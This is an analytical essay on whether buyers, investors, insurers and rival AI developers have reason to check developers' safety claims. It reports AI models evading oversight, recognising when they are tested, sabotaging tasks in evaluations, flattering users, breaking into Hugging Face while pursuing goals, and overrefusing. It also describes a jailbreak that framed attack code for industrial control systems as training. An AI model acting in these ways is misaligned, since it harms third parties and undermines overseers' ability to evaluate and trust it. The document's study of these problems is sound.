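Suppose a bank wants to use a model to answer customers' emails, and an outside review of the model would cost $50,000. The review has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would leak account details and cost the bank $2 million, so it is worth $200,000 to the bank, which should pay for it. Suppose instead that the flaw would help a stranger use the model to plan an attack that does $200 million of damage elsewhere. The review is worth $20 million to society but almost nothing to the bank. Refusing to buy the model wouldn't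 prevent the attack, because the stranger could still buy it.

Suppliers' contracts leave customers with most of the cost of a leak. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If the bank paid $200,000 a year, it could recover at most a tenth of its $2 million loss. Anthropic offers comparable terms, though both companies protect customers against intellectual property claims. These terms give customers a strong reason to check a model before buying it. But CSIS adds that even large companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few developers sell the most capable models.

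Some companies already publish tests of the risks that worry customers. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security company F5, ranks models by how easily an attacker can manipulate them, for example with hidden instructions in a document. Ubicloud, a cloud company, tests open models on five "deployment concerns", including whether an attacker can extract a secret and whether the model stays faithful to the material it receives. Both companies have products to sell, so their rankings are better evidence of what customers fear than of which model is safest.

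A customer may also want fewer safeguards. In 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its models. When the company refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index on December 1, 2026, to help "users and decision-makers" choose between them. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether a model still refuses a harmful request when the user tries common tricks.

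Artificial Analysis runs the index's tests itself instead of relying on what developers report, which makes the index an outside check in a way that the Future of Life Institute's grades are not. It tests closed models through the developer's service. It runs open models on its own computers without separate safety filters, because a determined attacker could also run them without filters. A customer who adds filters to an open model may therefore get better protection than the score suggests.

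Artificial Analysis pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same kind of harm. Its score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, because a model that refused everything would rank first on refusal rate alone. The refusal rate carries more weight. If it counted twice as much in an ordinary average, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, while one that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score about 92.

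The combined score can still hide differences in safety. With the same weights, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 90. So does a model that refuses 85% and answers 100%, although it lets through three times as many harmful requests. A business would probably prefer the second model because it answers all of its customers' legitimate questions, even though the first is safer for everyone else. Artificial Analysis also publishes the refusal rates separately, and these are a better guide for anyone worried about harm to outsiders.

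At launch, the index covers cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological and other weapons. Artificial Analysis has postponed several of the risks that customers worry about most, including leaks of personal data and agents that misuse the software they control. It has also left out bias and manipulation, because people disagree about the right response. This is a sensible place to start, and it avoids the political judgements that affect the Future of Life Institute's grades. But it means that an index for buyers mostly measures harm to other people. A buyer might still care about some of these harms, for instance because a user's family could sue if the buyer's chatbot encouraged the user to self-harm.

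A refusal test also doesn't show what an agent will do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Artificial Analysis mentions recent incidents in which models pursued a goal with damaging side effects. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing this, and a perfect score for refusing harmful requests would not have ruled out the break-in.

Artificial Analysis launched the index alongside a list of business risks it had developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. More than twenty other organisations supported the work, including AI21 and Naver, which build their own models. The index focuses on the harms of most concern, which industry partners helped identify. Another partner, Scale AI, created FORTRESS, one of the five evaluations.

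There is no sign that any partner influenced a model's score, and companies that build and buy these systems know a lot about how they fail. But partners who help decide which harms count can affect a ranking without changing any model's results. Nvidia and Microsoft had also just bought shares in Anthropic in a $26 billion private sale to six companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It would help if Artificial Analysis published who proposed each harm, who wanted any left out and what each partner contributed.

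### What buyers ask of suppliers

Most companies buy software through a procurement process, where staff compare suppliers and ask them for evidence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises buyers to request current evaluation results, any independent tests, incident response plans and explanations of changes to safety commitments. A buyer who followed this advice would do some of the work of a watchdog group, but the article is trade-press advice and doesn't show what buyers do.

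No published survey seems to measure how many companies read a system card before they buy. The closest evidence is a 2025 survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries. More than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. CSIS reports these figures from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. They suggest that companies take their own exposure seriously, though some respondents might not pay the extra amount in practice.

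A very large customer has the best reason to check a developer's safety metrics. In 2025, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue of almost $4.6 billion, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Either could pay for a thorough review with a tiny fraction of that spending and threaten to leave if the review went badly. But it would have little reason to publish the results, so smaller customers might learn nothing from the review.

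Governments could make buyers check harms they would otherwise ignore. Brundage and colleagues propose that public bodies require audits from developers that want their business, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want government contracts to require developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government can also use its purchasing power in the opposite direction.

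### What investors learn from a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus, which describes its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026, had 335 pages, 93 of them about risks. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted only 38 pages of its filing to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but Altman has signalled that the company won't go public for now, so investors have no public OpenAI prospectus to compare with these.

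Anthropic wrote its system cards partly to explain why it was safe to release a model. In a prospectus, a company has more reason to list everything that might go wrong, because investors who lose money may sue if it failed to warn them. Comparing the two can therefore be useful. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic admitted it makes judgement calls about releases and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. In a draft, Anthropic also warned that models may know when they are being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes the passage and notes that the draft gave no figure for spending on safety.

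These warnings are hard to use as safety figures. An investor who reads that a model might resist being shut down still doesn't know how likely this is or whether it has become more likely since the last release. Companies also tend to list every risk their lawyers can identify. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, thezvi found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

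Investors have reason to care about smaller failures. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate issue with "model misbehavior" is whether it prevents AI companies from growing. An incident can delay a product or lead to new regulation, and Anthropic warned that an accident at another developer could also hurt its business. Lawsuits can also make shareholders bear the cost of harm to other people. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they built models they knew could cause catastrophic harm.

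The incentive is weakest for the worst outcomes. thezvi points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor comparing the two can therefore ignore that possibility, however likely it is.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 and opened at $111.50, about 34% above the offer price of $83. The company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, and this growth could explain a high price even if no investor had read the section on risks. The price is therefore weak evidence that the market preferred safety to speed, although Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggested before the sale that a high valuation would show this.

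The listing creates two new kinds of reader with a financial motive. One is the shareholder, who can sue if the company misled investors about something important. SB 53 does not let shareholders bring their own cases. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A shareholder who later lost money might try to use that promise in court.

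The other is the short seller. Suppose a fund has bet $50 million against Anthropic and could check a safety claim for $50,000, with a 10% chance of exposing an error. The check is worthwhile if exposing the error would lower the share price by more than 1%, because a 10% chance of making $500,000 covers the cost. That is a large drop for a single figure in a system card to cause, about three and a half times the average one-day loss when American factories first published their pollution data. A short seller is more likely to look for a hidden incident than for a mistake in a virology test, and will gain from making whatever it finds sound as bad as possible.

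Shareholders who want a safer company can sell their shares, but they can't take control. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal explains that public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. This arrangement also protects the company from shareholders who want it to spend less on safety.

### How insurers use AI risk

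An insurer may have to pay for harm to strangers, so it can have a reason to prevent harm that its client would ignore. The Institute for Law & AI compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers most of the street pays fewer claims when fires don't spread. An insurer with thousands of clients using the same model would similarly benefit if a review led the developer to fix the model.

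Insurers often don't know which clients use AI, let alone which model. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, 144 people in the London insurance market answered mostly from opinion, because underwriters (who decide what to insure and at what price) collect little data on AI. Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from their policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026.

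Insurers may not use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, has permission to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so. Many older policies don't mention AI and may cover it by default. A report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from this kind of cover, which nobody had priced. The table shows some of the terms, from CSIS.

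| Insurance | Terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, aiSure | Pays if a model performs worse than an agreed level | Sold since 2018 |
| Armilla | Covers poor performance, false output and regulatory violations, up to $25 million | On sale |
| AIUC | Covers up to $50 million per client | On sale |
| OpenAI's own cover | Up to $300 million for emerging AI risks | Reported in October 2025 |
| Standard exclusion for general liability | Removes cover for generative AI | Available to insurers since January 2026 |
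| W.R. Berkley exclusion | Bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI | Filed with a regulator |

The insurer Munich Re comes closest to being a reader who loses money when a safety metric is wrong. It agrees an accuracy or error rate with the client for a particular use, and in one case it evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring it. Munich Re pays if the figure is too optimistic, so it has a strong reason to check. But the insurance covers how well a tool works for the business that uses it, so a developer's claims about biological weapons would not affect the price. Beazley, another insurer, asks clients how they manage AI before it will cover them, which could improve their practices if it verifies the answers. Insurers that exclude AI from their policies have no reason to study it.

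Payout limits also weaken insurers' incentive to study catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $50 million accident and a $5 billion one, so it gains more from preventing common, medium-sized losses. OpenAI's reported $300 million in coverage is only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Cyber insurance, which covers some AI incidents, usually excludes injuries and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*.

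Insurers read some of what developers publish. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws for a general release. Insurance Times reported that the decision "sent ripples" through the cyber insurance industry, and an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society suggested that actuaries reconsider how often they expect attacks. Because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, insurers had little way to test the claim themselves. Ed Pocock, writing for the insurance broker Gallagher, asked what reinsurers should do when developers withhold their most capable models from the people who normally evaluate them.

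Cyber insurance also shows that a large market doesn't guarantee careful checking. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover while requiring little security from their clients. By routinely reimbursing ransoms, insurers may have helped to finance the attackers. CSIS replies that these insurers lacked good shared data on past attacks and the tools to inspect their clients. It proposes a national database of AI incidents and licensed organisations to verify safety claims, with audits giving insurers stronger evidence than a questionnaire.

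Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on nuclear power. CSIS proposes adding a government guarantee for losses too large for private insurers, as the United States has had for nuclear accidents since 1957. The guarantee might persuade insurers to offer cover they now refuse. It would also shift the largest losses from developers and insurers to taxpayers, so the government would need to check the safety claims, or require someone else to check them, before agreeing to pay.

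## Rival developers and the effect of competition

A developer checking a competitor's claims already employs people who build such models, has the computers to run any public test, and may win customers if the competitor looks worse. In the condition p × G > C, a rival should therefore have a higher chance of success (p) and more to gain (G) than almost any other checker. Rivals do check each other's models, but mostly for performance and much less for safety.

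### xAI's chart and its missing system card

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it published a chart of scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Two versions of Grok 3 appeared to beat o3-mini-high, OpenAI's strongest available model at the time according to ChainCatcher's *OpenAI employees publicly accused xAI's latest AI model Grok3 of having misleading* (2025). An OpenAI employee replied on X that the chart was misleading because its bars did not measure the same thing.

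xAI had obtained its highest scores with a method called "cons@64", which gives the model 64 attempts at each problem and counts its most common answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different. It earns 0.4 of a mark on average with a single attempt, but nearly a full mark with cons@64, because the right answer will almost certainly be the most common of the 64. Grok 3 scored 93.3 this way and 77.3 with one attempt per problem, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025). The OpenAI model scored 86.6 with one attempt. Grok 3 was therefore 6.7 points ahead on xAI's chart but 9.3 points behind when both models got one attempt.

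Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, denied that the company had done anything wrong and pointed to OpenAI's earlier charts. TechCrunch's *Did xAI lie about Grok 3’s benchmarks* (2025) concluded that the truth lay somewhere in between. The OpenAI employee who raised the objection had an interest in defending OpenAI's product, but anyone could confirm the objection in a few minutes from published numbers.

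In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the omission with Musk's long record of warning about AI. Two of xAI's critics worked for competitors. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to comment for that reason, but called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless.

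Barak and Marks could both see that the card was missing, and Marks also made a claim about xAI's testing. According to Futurism, he accepted that Google and OpenAI "have issues" too, since both had released models without a card. But he said they at least tested for safety before deployment and wrote down what they found, and that xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was false to suggest the company had run no dangerous-capability evaluations, and nobody outside xAI could tell who was right.

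Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain if customers avoided Grok. This motive hardly matters for the claim that the card was missing, but it matters more for the claim that xAI had done no testing, because readers had to take a competitor's word for it. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release. The criticism may have led xAI to publish it sooner, though xAI was also overdue with a new version of its safety framework, which it had promised in February to deliver within three months.

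### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. Both relaxed some of the filters on their services so that the tests could run. They shared their results with each other before publishing them on August 27.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which the company ran the same tests on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The most laborious part used conversations of 32 or 80 turns, in which one Claude model invented the situation and played the user. Another Claude model scored the results, normally without information about which model it was judging.

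GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with plainly harmful tasks, including planning terrorist attacks, and usually did so after a simple, direct request. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Some models ended up encouraging simulated users who seemed to be delusional. Overall, Bowman and colleagues judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models.

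OpenAI (2025) tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. On questions designed to expose made-up facts, they refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, which avoided many false answers but made the models less useful.

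The companies gained good publicity and new evidence about their own models and the quality of their tests. OpenAI presented the results as "external validation" of its internal findings and mentioned improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.1 was better than Opus 4 on misuse and sycophancy. By the time the public read the most embarrassing findings, each company had already improved on the models involved.

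Anthropic's praise for o3 is probably the most believable result, because it went against the company's commercial interest. Other comparisons are harder to interpret because Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and in many tests OpenAI's models had to use tools through plain text instead of the system OpenAI designed for them. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. Claude models succeeded much more often in a test of secretly sabotaging a task, but most of the gap seems to reflect how well each model could work with Anthropic's software.

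At least one of OpenAI's tests had the opposite bias. The prompts for this test of conflicting instructions came from people attacking OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well on it. A rival has expertise that helps it check a model, but its own products shape its tests. Both companies warned against exact comparisons.

The models in this exercise were already on sale, so the results could improve later models but could not delay the release of the ones tested. Fortune (2026) later described the two companies' evaluations of each other's models as taking place before release, which was not true of this exercise.

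Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted AI labs to do more safety testing of rival models, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Bowman and colleagues expected such testing to remain a small part of Anthropic's work, because it takes a lot of organising and skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing tests that anyone could run would be easier.

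Anthropic's tool Petri puts models from any developer through the same simulated situations. According to the notes in *Petri*, version 2.0 has 362 starting scenarios and averages the scores given by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This makes it harder for one company's judge to favour its own model. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in a test. Outside researchers have since used Petri to get the same model to write about 600 lines of working attack code for industrial control systems by presenting the task as training.

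Anthropic has also tested rivals' models without an agreement. In summer 2026, it ran simulations designed to bring out harmful behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, as well as six of its own (Anthropic, 2026). So a developer can test the safety of a rival's models if it thinks the effort is worthwhile.

### Who gets to practise on a leaderboard

Rivals can also check the organisation that ranks them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, and others were at universities including Stanford and Princeton.

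"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, let some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Suppose all 27 had a true score of 1,300, and chance moved each measured score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The best of the 27 would score about 1,320 on average, even though its true score was still 1,300.

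The researchers also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's comparisons, while 83 models with public weights had together received less than a third. A developer can use this data to train a model to please the site's voters. In the researchers' experiments, adding it to a model's training data improved performance on similar questions by up to 112%.

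Cohere stood to gain from rules that removed its larger rivals' advantages. But readers don't have to trust Cohere's motives, because the findings rest mainly on records of the site's comparisons and on experiments that the researchers describe in detail. The site's operators disputed some of the figures and said that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked. That addresses the complaint about unequal treatment better than the one about selective publication, because the best of 27 scores is still inflated even if every developer is allowed to publish only its best.

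By questioning the leaderboard, Cohere could improve its position against all the leading developers at once. A small company would find it harder to justify a study of a single competitor. The leaderboard study also shows how rivals and academics can complement each other, since Cohere has experience competing on the site and the academics have less to gain from the result.

### Scores that rivals publish about each other

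Developers routinely publish figures for their competitors' models to use as comparisons in launch charts. These figures are fairly accurate when anyone can look up the correct ones.

When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it reported a score of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. About two weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 56% for the same model, using OpenAI's own coding software, Codex. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so each is worth about 1.5 points and the two scores differ by little more than one task. Anthropic's figure was the higher one, so the company evidently had not made its competitor look worse than an independent tester did.

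An earlier comparison, R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), is less even-handed. It sets the Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 beside Anthropic's figures for its own models. The last column of the table adds results from Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard, except for the GPT-6 Astra figure, which comes from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Its own developer's figure | A rival's figure | Leaderboard or independent figure |
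|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (version 2.1) | 82.7% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 (version 2.1) | 84.3% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (version 2.1) | 88.0% | – | 83.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (version 4.0) | – | 57.9% | 56% |

OpenAI's score for Claude Opus 4.8 matches the leaderboard, so it does not appear to understate a rival's result, although it is almost four points lower than Anthropic's own figure. OpenAI's choice of score for its own GPT-5.5 is more doubtful, because that score is 4.6 points above the leaderboard's. Each number may be correct for its own settings, since the harness affects the score. Even so, a chart that uses a favourable setting for one company's model and an ordinary one for its rival's will mislead readers who assume that the bars are comparable.

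Anyone can find such differences cheaply. Terminal-Bench's website gives the command for running version 2.1, and a checker only has to add the name of a model and pay for its use. The results also go out of date quickly. Version 4.0 dropped eight of its predecessor's tasks and revised 20, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* had Kimi K3.1 Pro in first place with 67.2%, and OpenAI had a newer Astra model at 64.1%.

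Safety claims have no equivalent of the benchmarks used to test capability claims. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A competitor could check the claim about intelligence against dozens of benchmarks on the day of release. To check the claim about alignment, it would have to choose its own definition of alignment, run simulations like those in the 2025 exercise, and persuade the public that its choice was fair.

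### Why rivals seldom test safety

Developers have less commercial reason to test a rival's safety than its capabilities, because safety tests win fewer customers. A business that learns that another developer's coding model is better may switch to it the same week, but most of the harm from a dangerous capability would fall on people outside the business. A developer is also unlikely to give a competitor a helpful-only model to test without a special agreement.

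Terms of service can make even ordinary access uncertain. On August 1, 2025, between the joint tests and their publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI engineers using its coding product as they prepared GPT-5. According to TechBriefly, Anthropic's terms ban customers from using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI said its use was standard benchmarking and safety work. Zaremba said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint evaluation. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, but this lets the company being tested decide where testing ends and product development begins.

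A developer that embarrasses a competitor also has to expect the same treatment. This does little to deter performance tests, because every developer already runs them and one more won't provoke a fight. Hostile safety tests are rarer, so the first company to publish them regularly would invite rivals to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic already criticize each other in other ways. Fortune reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest" and accused the company of "doublespeak". But insults about advertising don't give the other company's researchers a reason to spend a month looking for flaws.

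Shared weaknesses probably matter more. Suppose a developer shows that a competitor's agents can escape from their test environment, and customers withdraw $10 million of business from the competitor. The developer gains $3 million of that but loses $4 million because its own customers start to wonder whether its agents can escape too, leaving it $1 million worse off. Publishing a better benchmark score doesn't carry this risk, because it doesn't make anyone doubt the technology.

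Events in the summer of 2026 showed that this danger is real. If Anthropic had responded to the attack on Hugging Face by criticising OpenAI's safeguards, it would have looked foolish when it found the three break-ins by its own models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), every major developer had reported cyber incidents by mid-August.

If this explanation is right, rivals should criticise most freely when they don't share the weakness. The staff who criticised xAI over Grok 4 worked for companies that published cards for most of their major models. Developers of closed models have also stressed the dangers of open ones. Dario Amodei argues that a developer can't withdraw an open model or update its safeguards once people have downloaded it. This is true, but it doesn't apply to his own company's model, Claude, which is closed. According to Axios' *OpenAI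 and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), closed-model developers benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that this could lead to rules that protect the largest companies from competition. A regulator can use what closed-model developers report about open models, but should also consider what they would have reported about each other.

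Competition law is a smaller obstacle. It doesn't stop a company from buying access to a rival's model and publishing what it finds. Lawyers would worry more about agreements between developers. For example, if two developers promised not to release a model until it had passed the other's tests, that could look like a deal to restrict supply. American law also gives companies some reason to check rivals' claims, since it lets them sue competitors over false advertising, but courts tend to excuse boasts as vague as "most aligned".

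Finally, the public may not believe a rival's findings. Barak evidently expected this when he explained why he hesitated to criticise xAI. The rival can reduce this problem by publishing its code and transcripts, as Anthropic did for its blackmail scenarios, so that someone without a product to sell can repeat the test.

### When silence counts as bad news

Competition might make checking less necessary if it forced developers to disclose their weaknesses themselves. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It is known as unravelling, because the firms with the best results disclose first, which makes the silent firms look worse and gives the next best a reason to disclose too.

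Suppose three developers each know how safe their own model is. On a scale of 0 to 100, A's model scores 90, B's scores 60 and C's scores 30. Customers know the three scores but not which developer has which, and they pay more for a model they expect to be safer. If nobody publishes anything, customers expect 60 from each developer. A can do better by publishing its 90. Customers then know that the two silent developers have 60 and 30, so they expect 45 from each. B now does better by publishing its 60. Only C remains silent, and it gains nothing by doing so because customers can work out that its score is 30.

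Competition rewards honest publication only if customers can verify what a company publishes. If one developer could claim a score of 90 without anyone finding out, customers would have no reason to believe an honest rival either, and the rival would gain nothing from being honest. Customers can verify benchmark scores fairly well, but not an overall risk rating of "low". Outside checks are therefore useful even to a developer with nothing to hide, because they make its good results worth publishing.

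Customers also have to notice when a developer publishes nothing. Suppose half of them don't, and still expect 60 from a silent developer. B still does better by disclosing, but C now gets an average of 45 by staying silent (half its customers expect 30 and half expect 60), instead of the 30 it would get by disclosing. Specialists and reporters noticed the missing cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 within days, but large customers don't seem to have been deterred. Five days after xAI released Grok 4, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department had presumably made its choice earlier, but it did not delay the contract because of the missing card.

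Finally, the burden of disclosure has to be small. Suppose publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 20 points. A still gains by publishing, because it gets 90 minus 20, or 70, which is more than the 60 it would get if everyone stayed silent. B would get 40 by publishing but 45 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and customers cannot distinguish it from C.

Writing a long system card takes many specialists' time, but that may be the smallest drawback for a developer. It may give away a technical secret, and its admissions may appear in a lawsuit, as OpenAI's did in California, or in a headline. In its headline about Astra's launch, The Next Web reported that OpenAI said it had overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight, a behavior OpenAI had disclosed in its own launch material.

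Unravelling also requires readers to know that the company has something to disclose. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it can stop if a company might be silent only because it lacks the information. The argument over Grok 4 is an example, because xAI's silence could have meant that its tests had gone badly or that it had hardly run any. A developer that wants to preserve this ambiguity has a reason not to test.

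The evidence broadly matches these conditions. Developers largely disclose their performance scores, even unfavourable ones. When xAI launched Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it published a table of ten benchmarks in which competitors had the best score on seven, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026). xAI used the best available figure for each rival. It had little reason to leave out its weaker results, because readers could look them up elsewhere.

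Safety information has not followed the same pattern. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas and no settled norms for transparency among developers. Disclosure scores fell that year, partly because the researchers changed what they measured. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and had stopped answering the institute's survey. Readers of the Index could reasonably treat that silence as bad news, but there are probably too few of them to change what xAI does.

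California's SB 53 has since made it illegal for the largest developers to publish nothing about safety. They can still omit details from a document, such as how people performed on the same test or what result would have counted as dangerous, and fewer readers will notice this than would notice a missing document.

### The forecast that system cards will get worse

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong predicts that competition will increasingly tempt developers to publish misleading cards as models become more dangerous and the cards matter more. While the true risk is small, a developer can describe it honestly and still call it low. As the risk grows, a card has to be more misleading to reach the same reassuring conclusion. Governments will also be more willing to intervene, and developers will be more afraid of falling behind. A frank card could then cause a company to lose its position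 among competitors.

On this argument, a developer might want to keep several audiences uninformed: its own government, which could regulate it; foreign governments, which might respond with force; the public; and its own employees, who might object. Employees may be especially important. If a company builds a dangerous model, most of its staff may sincerely believe on weak evidence that it is safe, and outside criticism of a card could show them how weak that evidence is.

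Other problems in the forecast could arise even if developers act in good faith. If AI speeds up research, outsiders will have less time between a card's publication and any disaster it should have warned about. Developers will keep more of their methods secret, so more of a card's argument will rest on private information. They may also test earlier checkpoints instead of the model they release. AI will write more of the cards' text, and the riskiest period may be when its writing is good enough that staff rely on it but not yet reliable.

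Some developers and outside reviewers already struggle to assess new models. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Anthropic based its conclusion about one model's ability to work autonomously mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions, because the formal tests no longer settled the question. Apollo Research could not produce meaningful results on the same model because the model too often recognised that it was being tested. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on LessWrong, a reviewer who regularly works through these cards admitted that he had neither the time nor the knowledge of biology to judge OpenAI's choice of tests.

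Some errors also look like the result of haste. OpenAI (2026) released Astra on September 3, and on September 22 it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had set up the original evaluation wrongly. It also removed a comparison chart that it thought could confuse readers. But OpenAI found or accepted the errors and recorded the changes in public, as a careful publisher should. A developer that never corrects anything may have fewer readers to notice its errors.

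Other evidence goes against the forecast. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, when governments were already paying close attention and a misleading company would have had good reason to leave the rating unchanged. Anthropic's cards are also longer and more detailed than they were a few years ago. False statements about catastrophic risk are now, or soon will be, punishable by fines in California and Illinois. The forecast also includes forces that could improve the cards. AI could run more experiments and read more transcripts than people can, and governments, researchers and rivals will have more reason to look for mistakes.

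The forecast's account of incentives is still plausible, and long system cards or a single instance of candour don't rule it out. Nobody seems to have measured the quality of system cards over time. A researcher could take one card a year from each developer and calculate what share of its main conclusions include enough detail for others to repeat the test, and what share state what result would have changed the developer's mind. If those shares fell while the models became more capable, the forecast would look much stronger.

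### The penalty on openness

Critics of system cards may also make the problem worse, because they can write much more about a poor card than a missing one. One regular critic of AI developers said in July 2025 that he rarely wrote about xAI and Meta because they did so little on safety that there was little to discuss, even though he thought they were worse than the companies he criticised at length.

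Suppose publishing a card with some weak arguments costs a developer $4 million in bad publicity, and publishing no card costs $1 million. The developer saves $3 million by staying silent, even if its card would have been the best in the industry. Every careful review of the card raises the cost of publishing but not the cost of silence. This is the reverse of unravelling, in which silence costs more than disclosing a mediocre result.

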